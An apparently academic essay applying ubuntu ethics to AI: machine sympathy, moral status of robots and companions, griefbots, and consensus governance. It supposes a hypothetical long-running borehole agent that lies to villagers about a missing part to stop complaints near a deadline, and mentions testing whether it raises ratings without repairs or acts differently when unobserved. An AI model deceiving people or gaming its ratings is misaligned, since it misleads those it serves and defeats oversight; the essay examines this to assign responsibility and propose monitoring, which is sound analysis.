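| Feels good or bad about how they fare | No, it needs a feeling |

How much the feelings matter depends partly on which of Metz's texts one follows. In his 2024 chapter on community, Metz describes solidarity as doing what one can to meet people's needs, "typically out of sympathy", which suggests that help without sympathy could sometimes count as solidarity. He seems to require more in his 2022 book. As Carman reads it, identifying with a group includes emotions such as pride when the group succeeds, and solidarity includes being moved by how others are doing.

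### What would count as evidence?

Calcott and Earp observe that AI systems are arguably already objects of friendliness, at least for some people, but they leave open whether such systems can be friendly themselves. Asking the borehole agent wouldn't help much. Language models learn from text by people who have feelings, so a model might write that it was sorry about a dry well whether or not it felt anything. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it has feelings is just as hard to interpret. Chimpanzees' cooperation is easier to interpret because they didn't learn it by imitating human writing.

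Aims are easier to test for than feelings. Researchers could block the agent's usual supplier, give it an easy way to raise its ratings without repairing anything, or give it signs that nobody was checking. If it kept finding ways to get water to the villages, they could reasonably say it was aiming to do so, at least in the sense of "aiming" that depends on what an internal state does.

Researchers could also look inside the model. Suppose they found a pattern of internal activity that appeared whenever a villager was in need, and the agent stopped giving her priority when they suppressed it. The pattern would then play part of the role that a belief about her need plays in a person. The same experiment on a pattern associated with sadness could show that it affects the agent's behavior, but not that the agent feels sad. Such evidence could therefore support claims about the agent's beliefs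 and aims without settling whether it feels sympathy.

### The dispassionate peacekeeper

In his 2025 reply, Metz draws a distinction that may make the question about sympathy less urgent. He accepts Carman's earlier argument that anger can be a form of respect, but separates a thin sense of "respect" from a thick one. Thin respect mainly concerns how one acts, and means treating other people as important for their own sake. Thick respect concerns what one believes and feels, and includes really believing that another person has the highest value on earth. Metz holds that right action requires only thin respect and that thick respect is part of good character.

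His example is a peacekeeper who shoots attackers to stop them from killing a woman merely because of her ethnicity. If shooting them is necessary to protect her, he acts permissibly whether or not he feels any anger. If anger were part of his motive, it wouldn't show bad character and might even make him a better person.

Metz is discussing a human being, who could presumably feel anger on another day, but his reasoning seems to extend to a machine that never feels anything. The verdict depends on what the attackers are doing and whether the peacekeeper has to shoot them to save her. Neither fact would change if the peacekeeper were incapable of anger. By the same reasoning, an unfeeling agent could treat villagers with thin respect by telling them the truth and repairing the pumps where people most needed water.

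An AI system would probably still need a purpose, or someone else would have to supply one. Metz's 2011 rule permits very unfriendly treatment only when the person who inflicts it means to counteract the other's unfriendliness. A second peacekeeper, who hates the attackers' ethnic group and would have shot them anyway, might fire the same shots and save the same woman without meaning to protect anyone. Read literally, the rule forbids his shots. It would also count against a weapon that selected targets by ethnicity and happened to hit the same men.

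Thin respect doesn't meet the definition of solidarity, since the peacekeeper may feel no sympathy for the woman. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the 2022 formula requires people to respect others' capacity for communal relationship, which is possible without having such a relationship with them. But the theory also gives us strong reason to form communal relationships. If these require sympathy, an unfeeling agent can't form them. It could still help people form them with each other, for example by introducing two villages that could share a mechanic.

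The older formulas give different results. The 2007 principle requires only that an act promote communal relationships. These could all be between human beings, so an unfeeling agent could follow the principle completely. The 2011 version requires as much friendliness as one can manage. An unfeeling agent either fails because friendliness includes sympathy, or passes rather easily because it is already as friendly as something without sympathy can be.

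A lack of feelings can also affect conduct. Carman draws on philosophers who treat emotions as ways of seeing the world. On their view, anger can be apt, meaning that it correctly represents something as an injustice, and can draw attention to wrongs people might otherwise miss. Suppose one village's repairs are delayed every time a certain councillor telephones. A villager who noticed the pattern would be angry and start asking questions, but the agent might only record a series of delays. Its makers would need to give it another way to notice favouritism.

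They would also have to be careful about how it responds to the villagers' anger. Carman describes a harm called affective injustice, which people suffer when others demand that they moderate anger that fits what has happened to them. An agent trained to keep conversations pleasant might routinely cause this harm by asking people to calm down before it would discuss the broken pump.

Some work may require feeling as well as skill, though most people would accept less concern from someone repairing their pump than from a clinician. *Beyond the Algorithm*, which discusses clinical AI in Africa, uses ubuntu to explain why models built around optimisation can't fully capture some forms of good care. A patient frightened before an operation may want someone to be concerned about her, and a correct dose of sedative doesn't provide that.

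A machine that always acted rightly would not necessarily have ubuntu. In *The Virtues of African Ethics* (2023), Metz explains that in this tradition, becoming a full person is mainly a matter of character, which includes beliefs, desires and emotions as well as the actions that express them. Someone who calls a well-behaved system "an AI with ubuntu" is therefore claiming that it has thick respect, which good behaviour alone can't establish.

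### Tools and the people behind them

Metz's other answer is that the machine doesn't have to satisfy the principle. In his chapter in Okyere-Manu's collection, he says we can sensibly regard automated systems as "mere tools of their designers", who are the moral agents. On this view, the people who build and deploy the borehole agent are the ones who have to respect the villagers.

Metz's answer also covers more complex machines. One of his examples is a mining device that changes its direction and method of extraction as it revises its estimates of where the ore is. When a machine does harm, he holds that the fault lies with whoever released it while knowing, or having a duty to know, how it was made.

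AI agents in 2026 can plan and act for long periods, which makes this test harder to apply. Suppose that in the tenth week, with a deadline approaching, the borehole agent tells a village that a part is out of stock when it has actually sent the part elsewhere. The lie stops the complaints. Nobody at the council or the developer chose the lie or knew about it.

If the developer's tests showed that the agent lies when deadlines are close, the developer was wrong to sell it without dealing with the problem. If the developer warned the council and the council ignored the warning, much of the fault is the council's. But if neither could reasonably have foreseen the lie, the agent deceived the villagers only in the sense that a faulty gauge deceives a driver, and nobody is to blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

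The gap may be smaller than it looks, because once people know that long-running agents sometimes lie, anyone who deploys one has a duty to check for lies. But Metz's test concerns how a machine was made, and what an agent does in its tenth week also depends on the messages it has received and the plans it has formed since its release. To cover such agents, Metz would need to add a duty to keep monitoring them. The council could fulfil this duty by reading a sample of the agent's messages each week and checking its claims about parts against what is in the stockroom.

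Metz's discussion of institutions suggests another way to think about these agents. Carman asked whether Metz's theory can justify anger at structural injustice, where no particular person seems guilty. Metz welcomes her suggestion that institutions are quasi-agents. An institution has no natural capacity for relationships, but the people in it do, and it acts on policies that result from those people's choices. We can therefore judge that a policy treats people disrespectfully even when we can't trace it to one guilty official.

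Something similar might be true of the borehole agent, though Metz doesn't say so. Its readiness to lie near a deadline is a policy of sorts, which results from what people rewarded in training and left out of the instructions. Villagers could call the policy disrespectful before anyone had worked out whom to blame. The comparison is imperfect, because an institution consists of people who can notice what it is doing and object. An agent that works alone for a week has no such people inside it, so the council would have to assign someone to do this. Still, the comparison describes a long-running agent better than "mere tool" does, and human beings remain responsible for putting things right.

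### Engineered friendliness

If attitudes matter, engineers might try to build them into AI systems. Philosophers have already debated building them into people. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Ewuoso (2023), in *Metz on Enhancement*, defend such enhancement on Metz's own principles and answer his worry about inequality by saying that everyone could receive it. Metz replies that the state would then have to enhance every embryo without giving parents a say, which would be very uncooperative. If parents did have a say, some would refuse and the inequality would return.

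Calcott and Earp's case for enhancing friendliness itself is harder for him to resist, because he thinks acting rightly is roughly a matter of relating communally. They suggest that supervised use of MDMA or psychedelics might make people friendlier in this sense, and that there may be a moral argument for making these drugs more accessible.

Metz answers that enhanced people would deserve much less moral credit for acting well. They might do wrong less often, but they would show little good character, because the enhancer had steered their behaviour. He thinks enhancement may degrade them by sacrificing their capacity for virtue to make them behave better, and that it would change the meaning of friendship and marriage for the worse. He considers a spouse's choice free if she could have chosen otherwise and the choice comes from her own self, not someone else's.

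The argument about credit needs some limit, since nobody creates their own character from nothing. Metz himself suggests that universities could instil virtue by making students more aware of their biases and more attuned to other people's feelings. Presumably the students keep the credit because they still have to do much of the work. Gordon, Cheung, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, defend enhancement in a similar way, arguing that the objection is weaker when a drug or technology helps someone improve than when it determines the result. One of their examples is virtual reality that builds empathy.

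Metz and his critics discuss human beings, so applying their arguments to trained AI is an inference. Training produces whatever character a model has, rather than improving one it already had. By Metz's reasoning, a kind model would earn little credit for its kindness, and most of the credit would go to the people who trained it. His point about degradation transfers less well, because before training there was nobody whose capacity for virtue the developers could sacrifice. A lack of credit also doesn't make an act wrong. If the agent repairs the pump and tells the truth about it, it has treated the villagers properly.

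His worry about friendship seems to apply more directly. A model that developers have trained to be warm towards everyone has little room to prefer one user to another, and its warmth comes from their decisions. Calcott and Earp also discuss the psychologist Anat Perry, who argues that empathy has value because human attention is finite, so people have to choose whom to give it to. A model that can talk to millions of people at once doesn't have to make that choice, so even if it did feel sympathy, its sympathy might mean less to the person receiving it.

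## What does ubuntu imply about social robots and AI companions?

A machine that feels nothing can still become part of someone's life. A widower who talks to a companion robot every evening may start to say "we" about himself and the robot. He might then wonder whether he owes the robot anything for its own sake, and whether he should spend his evenings that way at all. Philosophers who start from ubuntu disagree about both questions.

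### Subjects and objects of friendliness

A being has moral status if we owe it good treatment for its own sake. For Metz, this depends on whether it can take part in communal relationships, either as a *subject*, which can show identity and solidarity, or as an *object*, which can receive them. Wareham (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* that something can be an object if typical human beings could think of it as one of "us", share its goals, sympathise with it, and harm or benefit it.

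A being that can be both a subject and an object has full moral status. One that can only be an object has partial status, which rises with the ability of human beings to befriend it. A rock has no moral status. Metz says a difference in this ability counts only if it is large, so a dog would have a higher status than a mouse if people were by nature much more able to identify with dogs. By the same reasoning, a person with severe dementia has a higher status than an animal with similar mental abilities, because people can identify far more easily with another human being.

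The widower's affection does not settle whether his robot is an object in this sense. For Metz, moral status depends on capacities, so an identical robot still in its box would have the same status. He also wants us to compare beings "upon full empirical information". If the widower would stop pitying the robot once he learned that it feels no pain when it whimpers, his pity is little evidence of its status.

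The hardest condition for a robot to meet is that people must be able to harm or benefit it. A person can break a robot, but it isn't clear that they can make things go badly *for it*. Some AI systems pursue aims, at least in the sense that they keep looking for ways to reach them, so someone could share a robot's aims or frustrate them. Metz's definitions don't settle whether frustrating an aim harms a thing that feels nothing.

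Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, interprets the idea of an object more broadly. Segun thinks this interpretation could bring care robots, robot nannies and possibly sex robots into the moral circle, because people identify with them and show them solidarity, while self-driving cars and autonomous weapons would probably stay outside. But this view relies on how people actually feel about robots rather than how they could relate to them if they knew the facts. It would also let a company raise its product's moral status by making lonely customers more attached to it.

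### Klara and Adam

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, use two robots from novels to explain what would make a robot a person. One is Klara, the solar-powered "artificial friend" of a seriously ill girl, Josie, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*. Josie's mother hopes that Klara can replace her daughter if Josie dies. Klara comes to believe that this would have failed, because what was special about Josie was inside the people who loved her, not inside Josie herself.

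Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient, brilliant and morally strict. He lives with a couple, Charlie and Miranda. Years earlier, Miranda lied in court to convict the man who had raped her closest friend. Adam reports her and gives away the money he has earned for the couple. Miranda goes to prison, the couple's plan to adopt a small boy fails, and Charlie smashes Adam's head with a hammer.

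Jecker and her co-authors conclude that Klara is a person in the African sense and Adam is not. They base personhood on communing with human beings and showing virtues such as loyalty, generosity and friendliness. They don't require sentience, noting that in African thought people can have duties to ancestors, who are not sentient, as long as the community maintains its ties with them. They add that Adam would count as a person for a Kantian because he can reason morally, and for a utilitarian because he can suffer.

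The verdict on Adam looks wrong under Metz's 2022 formula. People who misuse their capacity for communal relationship keep their dignity, so a human lodger who reported Miranda and gave away her savings would have full moral status, even if he was a bad friend. Adam seems to have this capacity too, since Charlie and Miranda later agree that he cared for them in his own way. It is less clear that Klara has it, because Jecker and colleagues leave it unclear whether she feels anything.

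The word "person" has two meanings, which is part of the trouble. Wareham distinguishes a minimal sense, which sets the threshold for rights such as the right to life, from a sense in which personhood is a moral achievement. Wareham knows of nobody who makes these rights depend on the achievement. Jecker and colleagues come close, since they hold that a being's moral status depends partly on how well it uses its capacity to relate to others. But they quote Gyekye's remark that a human being who fails to become a person is still not "a beast or a tree", and they think that even Adam deserved some respect because he had lived among people. They think his owners could have reprogrammed or even destroyed him if he was dangerous, but that Charlie was wrong to attack him with a hammer.

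### A robot or a child

Suppose Klara, a robot, and Josie, a human, are trapped in a burning house and a rescuer can save only one of them. Jecker and colleagues say that the rescuer should save Josie, other things being equal, and that a robot rescuer should do the same. They argue that a being's moral status depends on how well it relates to *humans*. They don't argue that humans may favour their own kind, because robots could then favour robots.

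But they also imagine Klara-Q+, a later model that relates to Josie better than any human could. By their own criteria, Klara-Q+ should come first. They still prefer the human because "our standpoint is a human one", and make an exception only when other things are not equal, such as when the human is Hitler. So their preference for humans does not follow from their criteria for personhood.

They find some support for it in the behaviour of American soldiers in Iraq, who gave their bomb-disposal robots medals and funerals but still sent them to the bombs first. People might treat a tool they had grown fond of the same way, and the soldiers' behaviour doesn't show that their priorities were right.

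Metz's account determines whom to rescue once we know whether Klara can be a subject of friendliness or only an object of it, but we don't know which. If she can only be an object, she has partial moral status, and the rescuer should save Josie. If she can also be a subject, she and Josie have equal dignity. Josie's mother should then still save Josie, because of the life they have shared, but a passing stranger would have no reason to prefer either.

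### Could a machine have full status?

Wareham argues that a robot could, in principle, have the moral status of a person. Some African views rule this out because they require a person to belong to the human species. Wareham finds this requirement arbitrary, partly because it gives no reason to save a healthy person before an infant born without a brain. Metz's account favours human beings only because no other beings so far clearly meet its conditions.

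The main objection is that a machine could only simulate sympathy. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block similarly argued that a program can produce the right words without understanding them. Wareham answers that future AI may be partly organic, and that it is worse to deny moral status to a being that has it than to grant it to one that doesn't, just as denying slaves equal status was surely worse than the ancient Egyptians' reverence for cats. Wareham also cites Mark Bedau's estimate that an unthinking device would have to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe to pass for human in conversation. A machine that consistently seemed to care would therefore probably care.

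This last argument has become much less persuasive since Wareham first published it in 2021. Bedau's estimate applies to a machine that looks up each reply in a gigantic table, but language models now hold sympathetic conversations without such a table. Whether or not these models understand anything, a convincing conversation is much weaker evidence of sympathy than it once seemed.

The point about mistakes is stronger, but attributing too much moral status to robots can also do harm. If a hospital wrongly gave its care robots full moral status, a nurse in a fire might toss a coin to decide whether to save a robot or a patient. The risk of error is a good reason not to torment robots that might have feelings, but a weaker reason to treat them as our equals when someone's life is at stake.

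Wareham argues that people could befriend a machine, citing the sympathy that audiences feel for film robots such as Chappie and people who treat real robots as companions. Chappie has feelings in the story, though, so our sympathy for him suggests only that we could befriend a robot that had feelings. If such robots are possible, Wareham thinks their makers should consider in advance how people would welcome them and what fear and exclusion the robots might face.

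### Moral friends

In *On De Facto Moral Friends and a Two-Level, Multimodal Account*, Ganya (2023) doubts that outsiders should have to pass a test to have moral status. Ganya objects that Metz provides no way to measure degrees of friendliness, and borrows a counterexample from Molefe in which Martians love one another just as we do but, for some biological reason, can never interact with human beings. Under Metz's account, they would have no moral status because they can't relate to *us*. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to Jecker and colleagues.

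Ganya's alternative has two levels. At the first, humans recognise other members of their own group by shared properties. At the second, animals, ecosystems, humanoid robots and embryo-like structures grown from stem cells can be "de facto moral friends". We owe it to them not to exploit them, whatever their properties, because treating others well is part of our own humanity. The account is "multimodal" because it combines several strands of ubuntu (community, virtue and the search for consensus) instead of deriving everything from one.

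This protects the Martians, but it makes it hard to exclude anything. If a humanoid robot needs no particular property to be a moral friend, it's unclear why a toaster can't be one too. Ganya wants us to protect a friend's "basic moral priorities", which seems to presuppose that the friend has interests, and having interests is a property. The account also bases our duty to a dog on what kindness does for our own humanity, but the dog's pain seems a better reason. Ganya leaves open whether moral friends have the same privileges as full members, so the account doesn't settle which to rescue if we can't rescue both.

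The entries for Metz and Ganya in the last two columns are inferences from their accounts.

| Account | What gives a robot moral status | Must it have feelings? | Klara or Josie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz | Being able to give and receive friendliness (full) or only receive it (partial) | For full status, yes, if solidarity requires sympathy | Josie, unless Klara can be a subject too |
| Jecker and colleagues | Communing with people and showing social virtues | No | Josie |
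| Ganya | Our duty not to exploit others | No | Not settled |

### Robots in place of people

The widower may not owe his robot anything, but he can still ask how it affects his relationships with other people. *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (Friedman, 2022) begins with a similar case. In the 2019 documentary *Hi, AI*, a Texan called Chuck takes a humanoid robot called Harmony on a road trip and tries to start a romance with her.

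Friedman uses ubuntu as an ideal of character, much as Shutte did, and not as Metz's principle of right action. She argues that we become fully human through relationships of human equality, reciprocity and solidarity, and that a relationship with a present-day robot has none of these. Chuck can buy and sell Harmony, so they are not equals. Harmony can imitate affection but can't return his. It also can't feel solidarity with him, because it has no emotions. So Chuck can't become more fully human through Harmony alone. People also have limited time and attention for relationships, as Joanna Bryson has argued. If Chuck gives Harmony the time and attention he would have given to other people, the robot keeps him from becoming more fully human, which Shutte called our deepest moral obligation.

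The conclusion depends on whether robots crowd out human relationships. Friedman doesn't call for a ban, and she accepts that robots can bring people together. For instance, the robot Kaspar helps autistic children practise social interaction, though its developers worry that some children may find it more comfortable than people. Other social robots have started conversations among residents of a community for older adults. Friedman replies that the moral growth comes from the human relationships that follow, not from the robot. That seems right, but it still means a child might have good reason to spend many hours with Kaspar.

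Chuck could neglect his friends just as badly by restoring motorbikes, so limited time isn't a problem specific to robots either. Harmony is more worrying because it might relieve the loneliness that would otherwise have led him to look for someone.

Whether a social robot does its job well may depend on the household. In *The Ubuntu Robot*, Coeckelbergh (2022) compares robots to words as Ludwig Wittgenstein understood them, because their meaning comes from how people use them in shared activities. A robot that serves coffee has to follow the local rules of coffee drinking, or people will think it has failed at the job. Where coffee is mainly an excuse for neighbours to visit, a robot that delivered good coffee to each person's bedroom would still fail.

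Robots can also change the activity, for example by introducing a new coffee ritual. Coeckelbergh hopes that they can help people reflect on and change their own culture, and he notes that Africans who move to the city already use WhatsApp to stay in touch with relatives in the countryside. His account is useful to designers, who might otherwise test a robot without watching what happens around it. But he wants robots to change practices for the better, and comparing robots to words doesn't show which changes are better. Designers would need something like Metz's principle to decide that.

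### Griefbots and sex robots

A griefbot is a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. After her friend Roman Mazurenko's sudden death, Eugenia Kuyda had one built from more than 8,000 lines of his text messages. Some of his friends found comfort in asking it for advice.

Metz's distinction allows a conditional defence of this. The bot doesn't care about anyone, so it can't be a subject. But the family can include it in their "we", much as the Asante of Ghana treat the dead as part of the family. Many grief researchers now think that a continuing bond with the dead can be healthy. The defence holds only if the dead person agreed to the bot, and the mourners understand that it is a very limited copy and keep up their relationships with the living. If the bot interferes with those relationships, the mourners owe it to themselves to stop using it.

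The conclusion is reasonable, but the claim that the bot is an object of friendliness adds little to it. Mazurenko's parents love their son, not the software. They could keep his photograph for the same reason, and nobody would think the photograph had moral status. The conditions matter much more, and a company could easily undermine them. If its bot writes "I miss you" whenever a customer has been away for a week, she will find it harder to stop using it.

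The strictest prohibition concerns sex robots. Okyere-Manu and Moyo had already objected that these robots conflict with a widespread African view of sex as a private matter between consenting adults. Ugar (2023), in *Sex Robots and the Objectification of the Human Body*, objects to their human shape. Ugar argues that human beings have dignity because they can commune with others, that they have vital force, and that Africans regard the body as sacred. Ugar concludes that building a copy of the body for sexual use treats the body as a thing. People who use the robots may then begin to see one another as things too, though Ugar admits to having no evidence for this last claim.

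Without that evidence, Metz's idea of dignity doesn't support a complete ban. If the robot has no capacity for communal relationship, its user can't degrade that capacity, so any wrong must be done to a human being. Ugar mentions the clearest case, in which a customer orders a robot that looks like a real person he fantasises about. If she hasn't agreed, he is using her likeness for his own ends with no regard for her. A robot that resembles nobody real would wrong people only through its effects on how users treat them. The appeal to sacredness doesn't depend on effects, but it will persuade only those who already accept it.

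Ugar also considers people who can't find a partner, perhaps because of a disability, and answers that sex is morally acceptable only when both parties can return affection. This condition is too strict, because it would also rule out sexual devices that don't look human, which Ugar is willing to allow even though they can't return affection either.

### Do AI companions replace human ties?

Friedman's warning and the defence of griefbots both start from the value of human relationships. They differ mainly because Friedman is considering machines that replace other people, while the defence assumes that Kuyda will keep seeing her friends. The same principle can therefore permit a companion that leaves someone's human ties intact and count heavily against one that displaces them. Better evidence about whether companions displace human ties would settle much of the disagreement about them,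 though it wouldn't settle whether the body is sacred or whether a robot can feel.

A survey of users would not be enough. Suppose it found that people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than people who don't. Friedman's argument would lead us to expect this if companions crowd out friends. But we would also expect it if people turn to AI because they are already lonely, or if something else, such as moving to a new town, causes both.

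Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by offering a companion to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and comparing how much time each half spends with other people six months later. They should also ask the volunteers' friends and relatives about this, because someone who feels less lonely may not notice that he has stopped visiting his sister.

Segun's argument needs similar evidence. Segun argues that companies adopt AI for profit, and that their recommendation systems isolate people and so threaten friendship and solidarity. Segun cites research that found depression to be three times as common among young adults on social media, but depressed people may spend more time online. Another of Segun's examples shows more clearly how AI can harm a community, because the software directly interfered with people who were acting together. In October 2020, Nigerians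 protesting against police abuses shared photographs and videos of the abuses on Facebook, whose automated moderation flagged the images as false and deleted them.

Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, is concerned more with what people get used to than with how much time they spend with machines. Chatbots now listen and console, but they don't share in human social life. Naidoo argues that talking to them risks accustoming people to one-sided interaction, without the mutual recognition, shared vulnerability and accountability that ubuntu emphasises. If so, the widower could become a worse friend even if he saw his friends as often as before, perhaps because he now expects them to listen as patiently as the robot does. An experiment that counted only his visits would not detect this change.

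Naidoo thinks developers can design AI systems to support communities, even though AI can't itself be a bearer of ubuntu. But Naidoo warns of a "relational apartheid", in which poorer people increasingly deal with machines, for example in customer service and mental health support, while others still deal with humans.

Whether a chatbot makes this worse depends partly on what it replaces. A clinic that replaces its only counsellor with a chatbot takes a relationship away from its patients, but a clinic that never had a counsellor may give them something they lacked, at least late at night. Even then, the health department may feel less pressure to hire a counsellor once the chatbot is running. The department couldn't justify that under Metz's principle, because patients who can't afford a private therapist have the same capacity for communal relationship as those who can.

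## Does ubuntu require consensus, and could consensus govern AI?

Nobody in that example asks the patients whether they want a chatbot. Many defenders of ubuntu would object, because they think a community should settle shared questions by talking until everyone can accept the result. Metz used twelve judgements to reach his principle, and one was that it is wrong to make policy while people still dissent. The people affected might also use consensus to set the weights and cut-offs that his principle leaves out.

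### How Akan councils decided

Wiredu's *Demokratie und Konsens in traditioneller afrikanischer Philosophie* (1998), the German translation of a 1995 essay, describes government among the Ashanti, an Akan people of Ghana. Their basic political unit was the lineage, meaning everyone in a town descended from the same woman. Its members chose a head by discussion, usually a senior man known for wisdom and persuasive speech. Their language had no traditional word for voting. The lineage heads formed the town council under a chief, whose official word was law only when it expressed what the council had agreed. Oladipo's *Tradition and the Quest for Democracy in Africa* quotes K. A. Busia's report that councillors aimed at unanimity and "talked until this was achieved".

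Consensus did not require people to agree about everything. In *Democracy by Consensus*, Wiredu distinguishes agreement about what is true, or what ought to be done, from agreement about what to do. He thinks people can compromise on what to do but not on what they believe, because nobody can come to believe something merely out of goodwill. A town that can't agree whether a new well would run dry might still agree to dig a cheap one first.

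Some choices, such as whether to go to war, have no halfway point. The minority then has to set its doubts aside and go along with the others. Wiredu calls this the hardest challenge for consensus, and thinks it is manageable only if the same people aren't always in the minority.

He objects to majority rule because a group can have a seat on a council and still lose every vote. It then has what he calls formal representation but not substantive representation, because its will has no part in the decisions. He considers substantive representation a basic human right. He recalls that Ghana's dominant party after independence had the slogan "We are many and they are few", and says that some elected African governments pass over areas that voted against them when handing out development projects.

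Wiredu therefore proposes a democracy without parties in the usual sense. People could still form associations and campaign for their ideas, but no association would win the right to govern. Voters could elect individuals by majority. Each member would then consult people of every opinion in the constituency, and the members would govern together by consensus. Trade unions, farmers' councils and universities might also send representatives. Members could take a majority vote if they could not resolve a deadlock, but Wiredu would judge the system by how rarely they needed one.

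### Sharing power and building community

Metz argued in 2011 that ubuntu supports government by consensus among representatives. If people have dignity partly because they can share a way of life, the state has to let them share political power, which rules out dictatorship. Since they have this capacity equally, they should have equal influence. Majority rule shares power only weakly, since the losers get a fair chance of winning the next election but no part in the decisions made before then. Under consensus, everyone has a representative who takes part in every major decision. Metz adds that a law every representative accepts is more likely to benefit the whole public, as solidarity requires.

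He concluded that South Africans should debate a constitutional amendment to forbid party government. Short of that, he thought the African National Congress should appoint many more people from other parties to the cabinet.

Metz has two arguments for consensus, which need different evidence. One is that deciding by consensus is itself a way of showing identity and solidarity. The other is that it tends to produce these attitudes later, or at least to prevent division, because no group keeps losing. Only these later effects would matter under the 2007 principle, while the 2022 principle gives more weight to how legislators treat people when they decide.

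The argument that consensus is part of a communal relationship seems too strong if it means that every decision must be unanimous. Five friends who vote on where to eat are still friends, provided they all accept voting and the same person doesn't lose every week. Metz's definitions rule out subordinating people, but a majority can avoid that by taking turns or by leaving some matters to each group. Oladipo wants to combine consensus with substantial regional and local autonomy, which would reduce the number of questions everyone has to agree on.

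The argument about effects is empirical. Metz mentions the Paris climate talks, where negotiators from roughly two hundred countries used a Zulu method of resolving conflict and reached unanimous agreement in about two days. This shows that consensus can be quick even in a very large group, but not that the countries cared more about one another afterwards.

### What the critics say

The philosopher Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze replied to Wiredu in *Demokratie oder Konsensus* (1998). Wiredu had written that the Ashanti believed everyone's interests were ultimately the same, using the image of a crocodile with two heads and one stomach, which Gyekye also uses. Eze answers that the heads still have something to fight over, because each might enjoy chewing. He doubts that Shell's interest in pumping Nigerian oil quickly is ultimately the same as the Ogoni people's interest in survival. He adds that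 people who profit from an arrangement may encourage others to believe that "we are all the same". Eze thinks the only consensus a democracy needs is an initial one on rules that protect both dissent and agreement.

This is a strong objection to the 1995 essay, but Wiredu's 2001 essay doesn't depend on people having identical interests. There, consensus requires a compromise that everyone can live with and a shared commitment to basic morality. Wiredu accepts that a slave and a hardened slave master could never reach such a compromise.

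Dissenters may also give in for bad reasons. *On traditional African consensual rationality* identifies three kinds of conformity in such discussions, which are conformity to dominant speakers, to the majority and to the group itself. It concludes that consensus may make decisions more inclusive without making them better informed. Wiredu can reply that dissenters give up only their opposition, so they can still say they were right. He also expects the majority to give way sometimes. A council could check whether this happens by recording who gives way. If it is always the same people, the council is in effect using majority rule.

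*On agreed actions without agreed notions* (2014) argues that some issues are so bound up with values that no decision can be neutral between them, and that it may be safer to discuss the differences openly than to leave them unspoken. A polite agreement on such issues could cause the division that Metz hopes consensus will prevent.

The Ashanti councils also reached unanimity only among a rather small group. Women were rarely lineage heads, and young people had a recognised leader who could address the council but wasn't a member of it. Women and young people had some power outside the council, since the queen mother nominated the chief and an organisation of young people had to endorse her choice. Wiredu thinks bringing back government by lineages would be anachronistic, and Oladipo says the same about the ranking of clans. So this objection counts more against copying the councils than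 against consensus, though it is a reason to ask who takes part.

A unanimity rule also lets anyone who prefers the status quo block a change. Wiredu says that an exploiter's interests lack moral weight compared with those of the people exploited, so an exploiter has no moral claim to a veto. But somebody has to decide who the exploiters are. If that decision must also be unanimous, the exploiters can block it, and if it doesn't have to be, the majority can silence opponents by calling them exploiters. Wiredu allows a majority vote at deadlock, which would end the blockage, but a majority that knows a vote is coming has less reason to compromise.

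Finally, critics doubt Wiredu's history. He says the chief's office was sacred but that the chief influenced the council only through the persuasiveness of his ideas. Eze sees no reason to think that the Ashanti separated the chief's ideas from his sacred office, and suspects that much of his persuasiveness came from belief in the ancestors. *Rationality and Consensus in Kwasi Wiredu's Traditional African Polities* argues that if Eze is right, consensus can't work in modern, urban Africa, because its traditional supports have largely disappeared. Bernard Matolino defends Wiredu in *A Response to Eze's critique of Wiredu's consensual democracy*, arguing that his system has more appeal than Eze concedes. Helen Lauer later defended Wiredu as well, and Ani and Etieyibo (2019) reject her defence in *Negotiating Pre-Colonial History and Future Democracy*.

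Eze's conclusion seems too pessimistic, since the negotiators in Paris had no shared ancestors to appeal to. But Wiredu partly concedes the point, saying that political consensus grew out of a general habit of consensus in personal relations, and that Africans would now have to relearn it.

### Three uses in AI governance

In *Ubuntu in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance*, Akpah proposes councils drawn from across society to advise on AI or regulate it, and wants communities to have a real say in which systems are deployed among them. Other writers want communities to govern their data as a shared resource.

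Akpah is unclear about what counts as agreement. He describes traditional consensus as acceptable to everyone involved, but hopes that AI governance will produce decisions "that many people find acceptable", which is a much easier standard to meet. He also doesn't say what should happen when people can't agree. The last two columns of this table are therefore suggestions.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What counts as agreement | What happens at deadlock |
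|---|---|---|---|
| Community consent over data | The people whom the data could expose, or their representatives | Nobody maintains an objection to a stated use | Nobody collects the data |
| Deliberative panel | A cross-section of the public | Every member can accept the recommendation | The regulator decides after reading both sides |
| Joint approval of a deployment | Residents, staff, the developer and the public authority | Each accepts the same written terms | The system stays off, or runs only as a short trial |

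Consent over data works best when the group is small. If a developer wants recordings of a language with two million speakers, the speakers can't all meet, and one refusal would stop the project. Representatives would have to decide, and the speakers would need some way to replace them.

A panel avoids this problem because its deadlocks don't stop anything. But if it only advises, a regulator who disagrees can ignore it, so its members have less power than Wiredu's councillors. In response to the complaint that consensus is slow, Akpah suggests that small citizen panels feed recommendations into faster regulatory processes. This saves time because the regulator can make the final decision without consensus, but it similarly limits the panels' power.

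Joint approval formally gives residents the most power, but a deadlock may hurt them more than it hurts the developer, who can offer the system to another district while they go without. Residents may then accept terms they dislike, and the written agreement won't show why.

### The clinic decides

Suppose a company offers a village clinic a phone app that flags probable tuberculosis from the sound of patients' coughs. The nearest hospital is four hours away. The app is free for two years, but the company wants to keep the recordings. The clinic calls a meeting to discuss the offer.

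The nurse doubts that the program works on her patients. Several mothers think it will catch cases she misses. An elder believes it is wrong for a machine to tell someone that they are ill. After three evenings they still disagree, but they agree on a six-month trial. The nurse will write down her own opinion before she looks at the program's result, and only she will speak to the patient. The recordings will stay at the clinic. Patients may refuse to be recorded, and the village will meet again once the hospital's test results show who was right.

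This is the kind of agreement Wiredu describes, and it is better than any of the opening positions. The trial also helps them answer the only question that evidence can settle.

Even so, an objection could go unheard at the meeting. One woman has HIV and worries that the recordings will show how often she visits. She can't explain this in front of her neighbours, so she says nothing, and they take her silence for consent. The organisers could prevent this by collecting objections privately beforehand.

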